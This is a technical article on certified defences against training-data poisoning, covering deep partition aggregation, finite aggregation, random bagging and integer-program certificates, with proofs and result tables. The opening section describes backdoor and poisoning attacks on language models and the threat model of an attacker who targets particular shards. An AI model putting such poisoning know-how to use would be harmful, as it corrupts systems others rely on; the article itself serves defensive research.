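# Overlapping partitions and run-off voting for tighter certificates against data poisoning

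## Poisoning certificates from a vote among separately trained models

Data poisoning means inserting, deleting or altering training examples to change a trained model's predictions. Anyone who can edit a web page that a crawler will later collect, or who is paid to label examples, can tamper with training data without touching the model itself. Large training sets draw on so many sources that nobody checks every item. Some attacks target particular test inputs without changing them. Others plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a trigger, such as a rare phrase or a small patch of pixels, appears in the input.

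Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, each pairing a trigger phrase with gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after the trigger. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Since the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data, it makes sense to state a defence's strength as the number of poisoned examples it can withstand.

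Most defences are empirical, which means their designers study known attacks and find ways to blunt them. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, argue that the fatal weakness of such defences is the lack of any guarantee, because attackers can adapt, often with little effort. A certified defence provides a certificate for a given test input, which is a number r and a proof that no attack of size r or less changes the prediction on that input. This r is a lower bound on the size of a successful attack, and the bound may be loose. It holds even for attacks that nobody has invented yet, because the proof assumes nothing about how the attacker picks the examples.

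Levine and Feizi introduced deep partition aggregation (DPA), the simplest certified defence of this kind for deep networks, in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020). DPA splits the training data among many models and combines their predictions by vote. Earlier work bounded a classifier's average accuracy under poisoning, assuming that test data and clean training data come from the same distribution. DPA gives a guarantee for each individual prediction without this assumption.

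### The threat model

The attacker may insert any examples with any labels and delete any existing ones. The only limit is on the attack size, the number of insertions plus deletions that separate the clean training set from the poisoned one. Hammoudeh and Lowd also assume the attacker has perfect knowledge of the learning algorithm and the defence. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026), which applies the same kind of vote to language models, assumes the attacker's knowledge includes the dataset, the training order and the hyperparameters.

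Altering one example counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion. The double count also makes sense because in DPA the altered version may go to a different model from the one that trained on the original, so one alteration can affect two models.

The certificate is useful even without a clean dataset. Suppose a developer unknowingly trains on poisoned data and obtains a prediction with a certificate of 5. If the attacker made at most five changes, the clean data is within five changes of the poisoned data, so training on it would have produced the same prediction. The certificate does not guarantee that this prediction is correct.

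The same theorem covers backdoor attacks, provided that the trigger does not fool models trained without poisoned data, a condition stated in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023). For an input that carries the trigger, the certificate guarantees only that poisoning did not change the ensemble's prediction. If the trigger would also mislead an ensemble trained on clean data, there is no correct prediction for the certificate to preserve.

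### How DPA trains and votes

DPA starts with a hash function, a fixed rule that turns each training example into a whole number. Each example goes to one of k disjoint shards, chosen by the remainder when its number is divided by k. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, so with k = 50, an image whose pixel values sum to 311,042 goes to shard 42. They then train one base model on each shard. At test time, each model votes for one class, and the class with the most votes wins. Ties go to the class with the lower index.

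The whole proof relies on the fact that adding or removing a single training example leaves k − 1 of the models unchanged. This requires two conditions.

The hash must depend only on the example itself. If the developer instead assigned examples to shards in turn, following the order of the file, deleting the first example would move every later one into a neighbouring shard, and that one change could alter all k models. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) states a general condition that also suits graphs, where one item may depend on another. It requires that the shard an item is assigned to not depend on the value of any other item. Assigning examples in order is safe only where the attacker cannot change the order. For attackers who can flip labels but cannot touch the images, Levine and Feizi sort the images and distribute them evenly, so one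 flip affects one model and counts as one change.

Training must also be deterministic, so that the same shard always yields the same model. Neural network training ordinarily starts from random weights and shuffles the data, so two runs on identical data can disagree about a borderline input. A model's vote could then change even if the attacker never reached its shard. Levine and Feizi therefore sort each shard before training and use the shard's number as a fixed random seed. Giving each shard a different seed also makes the models' outputs less correlated. The image-classification code they adapted normalised its inputs with constants computed from the entire training set, so one inserted image could have influenced every model. They recomputed the constants separately for each shard.

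### The certificate

Let N(c) be the number of votes for the winning class c, and take any rival class c′. One insertion or deletion alters one shard, hence at most one model and one vote. The greatest harm it can do to the gap N(c) − N(c′) is to move a vote from c to c′, which takes one from the winner and gives one to the rival, so the gap shrinks by 2. After r changes the gap is at least N(c) − N(c′) − 2r. (If several changes fall in the same shard, the damage is smaller.) The winner keeps its place as long as the gap stays at 0 or above, or at 1 or above if the rival has the lower index and would win a tie. Write t = 1 for a rival with a lower index and t = 0 otherwise. Solving for r and taking the most dangerous rival gives the certified radius:

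radius = minimum over c′ ≠ c of ⌊(N(c) − N(c′) − t) / 2⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. Suppose 50 models vote on a photograph, and dog (class index 5) wins with 25 votes.

| Rival class | Index | Votes | Gap after the tie adjustment | Changes survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 3 | 13 | 25 − 13 − 1 = 11 | 5 |
| Deer | 4 | 4 | 25 − 4 − 1 = 20 | 10 |
| Horse | 7 | 8 | 25 − 8 − 0 = 17 | 8 |

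Cat is the closest rival, so the radius is 5. Five changes can narrow the vote to 20 for dog and 18 for cat, and dog still wins. A sixth can tie the vote at 19, and cat wins the tie because it has the lower index. If dog had the lower index, the radius would be 6. The prediction is guaranteed to withstand two altered images (attack size 4) but not three (attack size 6).

Papers differ by one in how they report the certified radius. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) defines its certificate with a strict inequality, and Ghitu and Wicker define the radius as the size of the smallest successful attack. Both would report 6 for the photograph where Levine and Feizi report 5. Here the certified radius means the largest attack size at which the prediction provably stays the same.

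The derivation rests on a pessimistic assumption, that changing one training example lets the attacker dictate the affected model's vote. This is the worst-case voter assumption, which Hammoudeh and Lowd define formally and call the unit-cost assumption. They point out that a single example has only a limited effect on a model in practice, so DPA may underestimate the true robustness of a prediction. The assumption reduces certification to counting votes, and the base models can have any architecture because the proof doesn't depend on their internals.

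The assumption underestimates robustness more when the shards are larger. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculated how many label flips it takes to change the prediction of each model in an ensemble of very wide neural networks. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, an ensemble of only ten such models withstood 219 flips for half of the test images it classified correctly, whereas counting votes among ten models can never certify more than five. With 1,000 models, each trained on about 50 images, the figure was 173. The advantage over vote counting disappears as the shards shrink, because a single flip can then change a model's prediction. So the assumption is roughly fair for very small shards and badly wrong for large ones, at least with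 base models this stable and against label flips alone.

### Certified fraction and the choice of k

A certified radius applies to a single prediction, so researchers describe a whole classifier by its certified fraction, the share of test inputs that the ensemble classifies correctly with a radius at least as large as the attack size. Levine and Feizi call this certified accuracy. It equals ordinary accuracy at attack size 0 and falls as the attack size grows. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) report in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* that DPA reaches a certified fraction of more than 46% on CIFAR-10 at attack size 10 and about 34% at attack size 20.

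The certified fraction is calculated as if the attacker could make a separate full-size attack for each test input, but a real attacker must use one poisoned training set for all of them. Accuracy after any single attack of size 10 therefore cannot fall below the certified fraction and will probably be higher.

Large certificates need many models, because the gap in votes cannot exceed the number of models, k, and the radius therefore cannot exceed k/2. But each model trains on 1/k of the data on average and becomes less accurate as k grows. Levine and Feizi measured both effects on CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). The median radius in their results is the attack size at which the certified fraction is 50%.

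| Dataset | k | Training examples per model (average) | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
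| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Digits are easy enough to classify that many poor classifiers can still vote well together. A model trained on 20 images is right only half the time, yet an ensemble of 3,000 such models is just 2.5 points less accurate than the smaller ensemble and has a higher median radius. On CIFAR-10, however, going from 50 to 250 models lowers accuracy by more than 14 points and nearly halves the median radius. With 1,000 models, the vote is right less than half the time, so no median exists. An ensemble of 250 may still be better than one of 50 against larger attacks, because it can in principle certify up to 125 changes for inputs on which its members agree, while an ensemble of 50 can certify at most 25.

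How much k can increase before accuracy suffers depends on the data. As a rule of thumb, Wang and Feizi propose dividing the size of the training set by the number of examples the task requires. They tested the idea on ImageNet, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, using ensembles of 3 to 16 models. These ensembles are much smaller than those in the table above, and the k/2 ceiling limits their certificates to single digits.

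### Where the certificate gives robustness away

Raising k is thus an inefficient way to get a larger radius. The radius can also grow at a fixed k, even under the worst-case voter assumption, because DPA leaves robustness unused in two places.

One pessimistic assumption is that every change narrows the gap by 2 votes, which can happen only if the change affects a model that voted for the winner. In the photograph example, switching a model's vote from horse to cat narrows the gap between dog and cat by 1, and changing a model that already votes cat doesn't narrow it at all. This doesn't help with disjoint shards, because 25 models voted dog and the attacker can pick any of their shards. It helps when each shard is used to train several models that don't all vote alike, because an attacker who changes a shard then affects models that didn't vote dog along with those that did. Wang and colleagues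 based finite aggregation, which uses overlapping training sets, on this observation.

The other is that DPA ignores how the models that voted for neither leading class rank those two classes. Twelve of the 50 models chose horse or deer, but each computes a score for every class, known as a logit, and so ranks dog above cat or the reverse. If nine of the twelve rank dog higher, a direct contest between dog and cat ends 34 to 16, a gap of 18 votes instead of the 12 in the plurality count. Rezaei and colleagues' run-off election adds this second round of voting, though the attacker can then also try to change which two classes reach it.

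## Finite aggregation: overlapping training sets and their certificate

Finite aggregation (FA), which Wang and colleagues presented at ICML 2022, splits the data into smaller shards than DPA does and uses each shard to train several models, so a corrupted shard also reaches models that never voted for the winning class. In April 2026, Mohgaonkar and colleagues still listed FA, DPA and run-off election as the state of the art among certified defences against general poisoning.

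### Splitting and spreading the data

The method has two settings. The partition number k has the same meaning as in DPA, where each model trains on 1/k of the data on average. The spreading degree d is the number of models that train on each shard. The method has four steps.

1. A hash function sends every training example to one of kd shards. For images, Wang and colleagues use DPA's pixel-sum hash, with kd in place of k.
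2. A pseudo-random generator with a fixed seed picks d different offsets r₀, r₁, …, r_{d−1} between 0 and kd − 1. Shard j goes into the d training sets with the numbers h(j) = (j + r_t) mod kd, one for each offset. ("Mod kd" means that the count starts again at 0 after kd − 1.)
3. The developer trains one model on each of the kd training sets, deterministically, as in DPA.
4. At test time all kd models take a plurality vote, with the same tie rule as in DPA.

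Wang and colleagues illustrate the layout with k = 3 and d = 3, which gives nine shards, nine training sets and nine models. With the offsets 0, 1 and 3, shard 0 goes to models 0, 1 and 3, shard 1 goes to models 1, 2 and 4, and so on, wrapping around to model 0 after model 8.

| Model | Trains on shards |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 6, 8 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 7 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 8 |
| 3 | 0, 2, 3 |
| 4 | 1, 3, 4 |
| 5 | 2, 4, 5 |
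| 6 | 3, 5, 6 |
| 7 | 4, 6, 7 |
| 8 | 5, 7, 8 |

Each model trains on three of the nine shards, a third of the data, as each model in DPA with k = 3 would. An attacker who corrupts shard 4 reaches models 4, 5 and 7, a third of the voters, and one corrupted shard in DPA with k = 3 also reaches a third. For any k and d, each model trains on d of the kd shards and each shard reaches d of the kd models, so both fractions equal 1/k. The method shifts every shard number by the same set of offsets, so each model gets exactly one shard per offset and all models get the same number of shards. With d = 1, each shard goes to one model, and the method is DPA.

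FA changes how much the affected models have in common. In DPA, a corrupted shard is the entire training set of one model, whereas in FA with d = 16, it supplies about one sixteenth of the training set of each of 16 models. Most of their remaining data differs, so these models can easily disagree about a difficult image.

### The cost of a corrupted shard

Under the worst-case voter assumption, the attacker can make every model that trains on a corrupted shard vote for c′, a rival of the winning class c. How much each of these models narrows the gap between c and c′ depends on how it voted before the attack.

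| Vote before the attack | Contribution to the gap before | Contribution after, at worst | Votes lost from the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The winner, c | +1 | −1 | 2 |
| A third class | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| The rival, c′ | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The most that corrupting a shard can narrow the gap is the sum of the last column over the d models that train on that shard. Rezaei and colleagues call this sum the shard's poisoning power. If a of the d models voted for c and b for c′, the power is 2a + (d − a − b) = d + a − b.

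Now sort all kd shards from the highest power to the lowest, and write P₁ for the highest, P₂ for the next, and so on. As before, N(c) is the number of votes for c, and t is 1 if the rival has the lower index and 0 otherwise. Theorem 2 in the paper by Wang and colleagues, put in whole votes, guarantees that no attack of size r changes the prediction if, for every rival c′,

P₁ + P₂ + … + P_r ≤ N(c) − N(c′) − t

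The certified radius is the largest r that satisfies this for all rivals. Finding it requires no further training. For each rival, a program computes the kd powers from the clean votes and adds them from largest to smallest until the sum exceeds the gap.

As in DPA, an attack of size r alters at most r shards. A model's vote can change only if at least one of the d shards it trains on was altered.

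Each of these models narrows the gap by at most the amount in the table. Adding these amounts shard by shard gives the sum of the altered shards' powers, so the gap narrows by at most this sum. A model that trains on two altered shards is counted twice, but this can only overstate the damage because no amount in the table is negative. The sum for any r or fewer shards is at most the sum for the r most powerful shards. If that largest sum is at most N(c) − N(c′) − t, then c still leads c′ by at least t votes after the attack, which is enough to beat it. If this holds for every rival, c wins.

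The proof also shows why FA never does worse than DPA at the same k, given the same lead as a share of the votes. A shard's power is at most 2d, which it reaches only when all d of its models voted for the winner. This maximum is 2/k of the kd votes, the same share as under DPA, where one change moves two votes out of k.

The condition "given the same lead" matters because DPA and FA train different models, and the theorem does not guarantee that FA's models are as good. Wang and colleagues expected them to be, since the models in both methods train on the same amount of data. In every setting they tried, the average accuracy of FA's models was within 1.5 percentage points of DPA's.

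Overlap alone does not improve the certificate. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* contains a generalised DPA theorem that also covers ensembles that copy each item into several training sets. It requires the number of changes, multiplied by the number of copies, to be at most half the gap. For FA's ensemble, this condition subtracts 2d votes from the gap per change, however the d models voted, so the certificate is no better than DPA's. Theorem 2 improves on it only because it uses the votes of the models on each shard.

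### Six voters and twelve voters

Wang and colleagues explain the gain with a picture of a cat. Of the six DPA models that vote on it, three choose cat and one each chooses dog, deer and bird. One poisoned example in the shard of a model that voted for cat can change its vote to dog, which ties cat and dog at two votes each. The attacker could instead change the vote to bird, which comes before cat in CIFAR-10's numbering and would win the tie, so with that numbering the certified radius is 0.

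Now let d = 2, so that twelve models vote, and suppose they vote in the same proportions, with six for cat and two each for dog, deer and bird. Cat leads dog by four. Each shard trains two neighbouring models. Suppose neighbours always vote differently, as in the order cat, dog, cat, deer, cat, bird, followed by the same six again, so no shard trains two models that vote for cat. The attacker does the most damage by poisoning a shard that trains one model voting for cat and one voting for deer or bird, and switching both votes to dog. This reduces cat's lead by three, two from the first model and one from the second, and leaves five votes for cat against four for dog.

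Cat leads by a third of the vote in both ensembles. One change can reduce that lead by a third of the vote under DPA, but only by a quarter (3 of 12) under FA. Cat's lead over bird, like its lead over dog, is four votes, or three after the tie adjustment, and the most powerful shard against bird also has a power of three. The certified radius under FA is therefore 1, whereas DPA certified nothing.

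The gain depends on which models vote for each class, even when the vote totals stay the same. Suppose the six cat voters were models 0 to 5. Five of the twelve shards would then train two cat voters each. Corrupting one of those shards could switch both votes to dog, erasing cat's four-vote lead and bringing back the tie, so the twelve models would be no more robust than the six.

So the improvement comes from disagreement among models that share a shard. As a share of all votes, the power of shard j is (1 + m_j)/k, where m_j is the winner's lead over the rival among the d models that use the shard, divided by d. If all d models voted for the winner, m_j = 1 and the power is 2/k, as in DPA; if they split evenly between the winner and the rival, it is half that. Overlap doesn't improve the certificate when the entire ensemble is unanimous, but the radius is then already at its maximum of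 k/2.

### Fewer ties

FA also reduces the penalty for ties. Both certificates subtract one vote from the gap when the rival has the lower index. That vote is 1/k of the total under DPA and 1/(kd) under FA.

This hardly matters for attack sizes in the middle of the range, but it can decide whether a prediction is certified near the ceiling. To survive an attack of size 24 with 50 DPA models, the winner must lead by 48 votes, or by 49 (98% of the vote) if the rival has the lower index. With d = 8 there are 400 models. Even if every model trained on the 24 corrupted shards had voted for the winner, a lead of 384 would be enough, or 385 (96.25% of the vote) over a lower-index rival.

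On traffic signs (GTSRB) with k = 50, Wang and colleagues certified 14.3% of test images at this attack size with DPA and 16.8% with FA at d = 8. They attribute the extra gain to fewer ties. Their results at other attack sizes fit this explanation, because the same ensemble certified slightly fewer images than DPA at attack size 15.

### What happens as d grows

Infinite aggregation, as Wang and colleagues call it, is the limit of finite aggregation as d increases and k stays fixed. It indicates how much overlap could add if the number of models were unlimited. As d increases, the shards shrink until hardly any contains more than one example. With random hash functions, each example then joins each training set independently with probability 1/k. Infinite aggregation predicts the class that a model is most likely to choose when trained on a random sample of this kind.

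Their Theorem 3 is the certificate for the limit. The normalised margin m is the winner's share of the vote minus the rival's. How much a change can reduce m depends on the kind of change.

In the worst case, inserting an example lowers the margin, as a share of all votes, by (1 + m)/k. The new example joins a random 1/k of the training sets. Before the attack, the models trained on those sets voted like all the others, with a margin of m. If they all vote for the rival afterwards, their margin falls by 1 + m, to −1.

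Deleting an existing example x can reduce the overall margin m by up to (1 + m_x)/k, where m_x is the margin among only the models whose training sets contain x. If x is unusually helpful to the winner, m_x is larger than m, and deleting x can reduce the margin more than an insertion would.

The prediction survives an attack of size r if the r costliest changes add up to no more than m. (The sum must stay strictly below m if the rival has the lower index.) An attacker can insert as many examples as the attack size allows, so the r costliest changes always add up to at least r(1 + m)/k. This yields a ceiling on the radius that the theorem can certify, and it is easy to compare with DPA's radius at the same margin, leaving rounding and ties aside:

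DPA: r = km/2

Infinite aggregation: r ≤ km/(1 + m), with equality if no existing example has m_x above m

For k = 250 and a margin of m = 0.2, DPA certifies 25 changes and infinite aggregation at most 41. The ratio between the two formulas is 2/(1 + m), which is close to 2 when the vote is close and falls to 1 as it approaches unanimity. The absolute difference is greatest at a margin of about 0.41, where the radius for k = 250 could rise from 51 to 73.

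For the earlier dog photograph, where dog's margin over cat is 0.24, the limit would allow at most nine changes instead of DPA's five.

With finite d the radius stays well below this, because the attacker chooses the shards. The average power across all shards is d(1 + m), which is the same share of the vote as in the limit. But some shards happen to have more of the winner's voters, and the certificate must hold even if the attacker corrupts exactly those. An attacker who knows the hash function can target them even with insertions, by adjusting a few pixels until a new image falls into the most damaging shard.

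In a rough calculation, the advantage builds up slowly. Suppose k is again 250 and each model votes independently, with probability 0.4 for the winner, 0.2 for the rival and 0.4 for a third class, so the margin is 0.2. Applying Theorem 2 to the expected number of shards at each level of power gives the following radii.

| Spreading degree d | Models | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPA) | 250 | 25 |
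| 4 | 1,000 | 25 |
| 8 | 2,000 | 27 |
| 16 | 4,000 | 29 |
| 32 | 8,000 | 31 |
| 1,000 | 250,000 | about 38 |
| Limit | – | at most 41 |

With d = 4, overlap gives no gain. About 2.6% of the 1,000 shards (0.4⁴), or 26 shards, have four models that all voted for the winner, and the attacker needs only 25 such shards to close the gap by changing all four votes in each. More generally, if p is the winner's share of the vote, the attacker has enough unanimous shards as long as 2d·pᵈ is at least m. This condition does not depend on k. An input whose winner has a large share of the vote therefore needs a larger d before overlap helps.

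The independence assumption is somewhat optimistic, since models that share a shard also share some data, but the pattern matches what Wang and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 with k = 250. The new certificate gave a larger radius than DPA's formula, applied to the same models, for only 0.33% of test images at d = 3 and for 15% at d = 5. For the photograph of the dog, the same kind of calculation gives a radius of about six at d = 16, one more than DPA's.

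Each increase in d also multiplies the number of models to train, so in practice the limit is out of reach.

### Random bagging

Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) had already studied infinite aggregation, under the name binomial selection, in *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks*. Bagging, an ensemble method from the 1990s, is closely related. It trains each model on a random sample of fixed size, drawn with replacement. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) proved a certificate for bagging in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*. The certificate relies on the same idea as DPA. If few examples are poisoned, most random samples contain none of them, and the models trained on those samples vote as before.

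Nobody can compute these classifiers exactly, because a dataset of n examples has 2ⁿ subsets and binomial selection assigns a probability to each one. Both groups therefore estimate the vote shares by training a limited number of models on random samples. Jia and colleagues train 1,000 models in their main experiments. They count the votes for each class and use the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard statistical method, to obtain a lower bound on the winner's true share and an upper bound on the runner-up's. If the winner's lower bound does not exceed the runner-up's upper bound, the method abstains. Otherwise it calculates the radius from the two bounds.

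Such a certificate can be wrong, because the random samples may be unrepresentative. Jia and colleagues limit the probability of at least one wrong certificate among their 10,000 test images to 0.1%, by dividing that 0.1% equally among the images. Wang and colleagues point out that this guarantee covers a test set of fixed size. A service that keeps answering queries has no fixed number to divide by, so its total probability of error keeps growing.

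Estimating the vote shares also reduces the radius. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 models vote for the winner and 200 for the rival, an observed margin of 0.2. With an allowance of 0.1% spread over 10,000 images and ten classes, the winner's share is only certain to be above about 32%, and the rival's below about 28%. The certificate therefore uses a margin of about 0.04. If each sample contains 1/250 of the data, the radius is below ten.

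FA with k = 250 and d = 4 also trains 1,000 models. In the calculation above, it certified 25 changes at the same margin, with no probability of error. FA's kd models are the entire classifier rather than a sample from a larger population, so counting their votes gives the exact margin.

Wang and colleagues go further and argue that deterministic partitioning usually works better in practice. They report that on CIFAR-10 the random methods certify less than 40% of test images at attack size 10 and less than 25% at attack size 20, against DPA's 46% and 34%. They acknowledge that the random methods assume a somewhat more general attacker, but this difference matters more than they suggest. Jia and colleagues count altering an example as one change, and their standard results allow alterations. Ten altered images count as attack size 20 for DPA, so the fair comparison is between DPA's 34% and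 a figure below 40% for the random methods, which doesn't show which approach works better.

On MNIST, bagging certifies more after the same correction. Jia and colleagues certify 91.1% of test images against 100 changes of any kind, including alterations, using samples of 100 training images. For DPA and FA, 100 alterations correspond to an attack size of 200, at which DPA with k = 1,200 certifies 86.5% and FA with d = 32 certifies 88.5%. The experiments used different networks and different amounts of data per model, so they do not isolate the effect of the voting scheme, but they are evidence against any general claim that the deterministic methods certify more. Handwritten digits tend to produce large margins, which lose proportionally less to the statistical bounds than small ones do.

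If the margin were known exactly, the random methods' certificate would in fact be slightly stronger than Theorem 3. Chen and colleagues use nothing but the margin. After r insertions, a fraction (1 − 1/k)ʳ of the training sets contains no inserted example. The models trained on those sets keep their margin of m, and the attacker dictates the votes of all the others. The winner stays ahead as long as

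(1 − 1/k)ʳ · (1 + m) > 1

which gives a radius of about k·ln(1 + m), where ln is the natural logarithm. For k = 250 and m = 0.2 this is 45, compared with at most 41 from Theorem 3. Replacing some of the insertions with deletions does not lower the figure, because in this calculation a deletion always does less harm than an insertion.

Theorem 3 is weaker even though it uses more information, namely how the models that saw each example voted. Jia and colleagues prove that their margin-based certificate for bagging is tight, so nobody can certify more from the vote shares alone without assuming something about how the models learn. Theorem 3 uses more than the vote shares, but it adds up the effects of separate changes. A training set that contains two inserted examples therefore enters the sum twice, although the attacker can take over its model only once. Theorem 2 has the same slack at finite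 d, wherever one model trains on several poisoned shards.

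## Counting the damage exactly when training sets overlap

Theorem 2 is valid but loose, because its sum over shards counts a model once for every poisoned shard the model trains on. The proof by Wang and colleagues first derives an exact expression that counts each affected model once, then replaces it with the larger sum, which is easy to compute. For example, with k = 50 and d = 32, twenty shards appear in training sets 640 times in total, but if the shards are picked at random, only about 530 different models train on them.

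A small example shows how this can halve a prediction's radius. Suppose 24 models decide whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog, with k = 8, d = 3 and the offsets 0, 1 and 2. Models j, j + 1 and j + 2 then train on shard j, wrapping around to model 0 after model 23. Models 0 to 20 vote cat, cat, dog, repeated seven times, and models 21 to 23 all vote cat. Cat wins by 17 votes to 7, and it also wins ties because it has the lower index.

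Five consecutive models, from model 21 round to model 1, vote cat. Shards 21, 22 and 23 each train three of these models, so each has a power of 6. The other 21 shards each train two models that vote cat and one that votes dog, so each has a power of 4. Cat's lead is 10, so Theorem 2 certifies one change (6 is at most 10) but not two (6 + 6 = 12, which exceeds 10).

Yet no two shards can do 12 votes' worth of damage. The three powerful shards all affect the same five cat voters, so poisoning two of them can switch at most five votes. Poisoning one powerful and one ordinary shard can also switch five, and poisoning two ordinary shards only four. Five switched votes produce a 12–12 tie, which cat wins. Poisoning three ordinary shards from different parts of the ring can switch six votes and make dog win, so the true radius under the worst-case voter assumption is 2.

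### The fewest shards that reach enough voters

Hammoudeh and Lowd set out the exact problem for regression, where each model predicts a number and the ensemble returns the median. Their certificate guarantees that the median stays within chosen limits, such as 15% either side of a house's true price. Take the upper limit alone (the lower one works the same way, and the smaller of the two radii counts). Each model then in effect casts one of two votes, "within the limit" or "above it", and the median stays within the limit as long as most models do. If T models vote, with T odd, and L of them are within the limit, the ensemble can afford to lose

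Δ = L − (T + 1)/2

of those L models. With 25 models, 20 of them within the limit, it can lose seven. When the shards are disjoint, each change costs at most one model, so Δ is the certified radius, and it equals DPA's radius for two classes.

When models share shards, the attacker looks for the fewest shards that together train at least Δ + 1 of the L models. The radius is one less than that number of shards. This is the partial set cover problem of finding the fewest sets in a collection that together contain a required number of elements. Here each shard is a set, and its elements are the models it trains.

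Hammoudeh and Lowd prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. They turn any partial set cover problem into an ensemble. Each element becomes a model, and each set becomes a shard that trains the models for its elements. Extra models bring the vote to the required margin, and the attacker cannot affect them because they train on no data. A fast way to compute exact radii would therefore also solve partial set cover quickly. The proof allows any assignment of shards to models, so it does not show whether the regular offsets of finite aggregation make the problem easier.

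A well-known greedy shortcut repeatedly picks the shard that reaches the most models not yet reached. This finds one attack, but a certificate must hold against all attacks. Set cover theory limits how much smaller the best attack can be than the greedy one, but the factor can be as large as 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/d, or about 3.4 for d = 17. A greedy attack on 30 shards might then prove only that the attacker needs at least nine. Hammoudeh and Lowd found that in most cases this loss cancels the entire advantage of overlapping over disjoint training sets.

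Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore use an integer program, an optimisation problem whose unknowns are whole numbers, and pass it to a commercial solver. They call this method overlapping certified regression. Each shard has an unknown that is 1 if the attacker alters the shard and 0 otherwise, and each model has an unknown for whether its vote changes. The solver minimises the number of altered shards under two constraints: enough votes must change, and a model's vote can change only if at least one of its shards is altered. Each prediction was given up to 1,200 seconds on one processor core, and most runs either finished almost immediately or reached the time limit. A run that times out still returns a valid lower limit on the number of shards the attacker must alter, so the certificate may be smaller but is still valid.

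However, the program as printed contains a slip. It finds the fewest shards that reach Δ models, when it should find the fewest that reach Δ + 1 and subtract 1. The two calculations agree for disjoint shards, but the printed version can overstate the radius by 1 for shared shards. In the cat example, suppose dog won ties, so that cat could afford to lose only four votes. Two shards are the fewest that reach four cat voters, so the printed program would give a radius of 2. But two shards can also reach five, so the true radius is 1. This error should be common when each shard trains many models, because the last shard counted usually reaches more models than the attacker still needs.

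Hammoudeh and Lowd tested five regression datasets and one spam filter, using ridge regression or boosted decision trees as base models. They counted a prediction as correct if it was within 15% of the true price (for diamonds and houses in Ames and Austin), 3 °C of the true temperature, or three years of the true life expectancy. The table gives the share of test predictions certified at selected attack sizes for the smallest and largest k they tried on each dataset, where k is the number of models in the disjoint ensembles.

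| Dataset (training examples) | k | d | Models with overlap | Attack size | Certified, disjoint | Certified, overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames (2,600) | 25 | 17 | 425 | 8 | 57.4% | 69.6% |
| Ames | 251 | 17 | 4,267 | 40 | 37.1% | 42.5% |
| Austin (12,000) | 51 | 13 | 663 | 10 | 29.9% | 35.3% |
| Austin | 701 | 13 | 9,113 | 80 | 25.3% | 24.7% |
| Diamonds (48,000) | 151 | 9 | 1,359 | 70 | 38.6% | 42.2% |
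| Diamonds | 1,001 | 9 | 9,009 | 300 | 24.7% | 25.3% |
| Weather (308,000) | 51 | 5 | 255 | 20 | 82.0% | 82.3% |
| Weather | 3,001 | 5 | 15,005 | 1,200 | 25.7% | 25.8% |
| Life expectancy (2,600) | 25 | 13 | 325 | 10 | 43.3% | 54.2% |
| Life expectancy | 201 | 13 | 2,613 | 60 | 23.3% | 24.6% |
| Spam (4,100) | 25 | 17 | 425 | 10 | 57.3% | 65.0% |
| Spam | 301 | 17 | 5,117 | 90 | 30.4% | 34.6% |

Across all reported settings, overlap changed the certified share by between −2.5 and +17.2 percentage points. The largest gain came on Ames with k = 25 at attack size 12, where a disjoint ensemble must be unanimous to certify anything. With k above 100, the gains never exceeded 7.3 points, and many were smaller than the standard deviation between trials, which was typically 3 to 6 points.

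The slip in the program inflates the gains for small ensembles, where one unit of radius matters most. Hammoudeh and Lowd's results for Austin with k = 51 suggest by how much. They also ran a variant that credits voters whose prediction withstands the deletion of any one training example, and this variant does count Δ + 1 models and subtract 1. The extra tolerance made no difference on the disjoint Austin ensemble, so the variant should come close to the correct count for the overlapping one. At attack sizes 1, 5 and 10, its gains over disjoint training were 1.8, 1.2 and 1.9 points, against 3.8, 3.3 and 5.4 for the printed program. Some of the difference may come from time-outs, which were more frequent with the variant. Hammoudeh and Lowd regard the variant's lower figures as the looser ones.

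They did not compare the exact count with Theorem 2 on the same votes, so their experiments don't show how much of the gain comes from removing the double count. Their main objection to Wang and colleagues' method is that it doesn't show how far its radius is from the best possible one, whereas a solver can prove that its answer is optimal.

### One attack against a whole test set

Exact counting also allows a certificate for a whole test set. This certificate is stronger than the certified fraction because one poisoned training set cannot be equally effective against every test point.

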